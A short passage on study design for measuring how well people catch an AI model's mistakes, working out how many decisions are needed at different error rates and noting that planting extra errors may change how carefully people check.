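Measuring error detection takes many more decisions, because only the cases where the model is wrong count. If the model is wrong 25% of the time, getting 290 useful answers takes 1,160 decisions per group, and if it is wrong 5% of the time, 5,800. Researchers can plant extra errors to reduce the number, but people who see frequent mistakes may check more carefully than they would with a model that is usually right.
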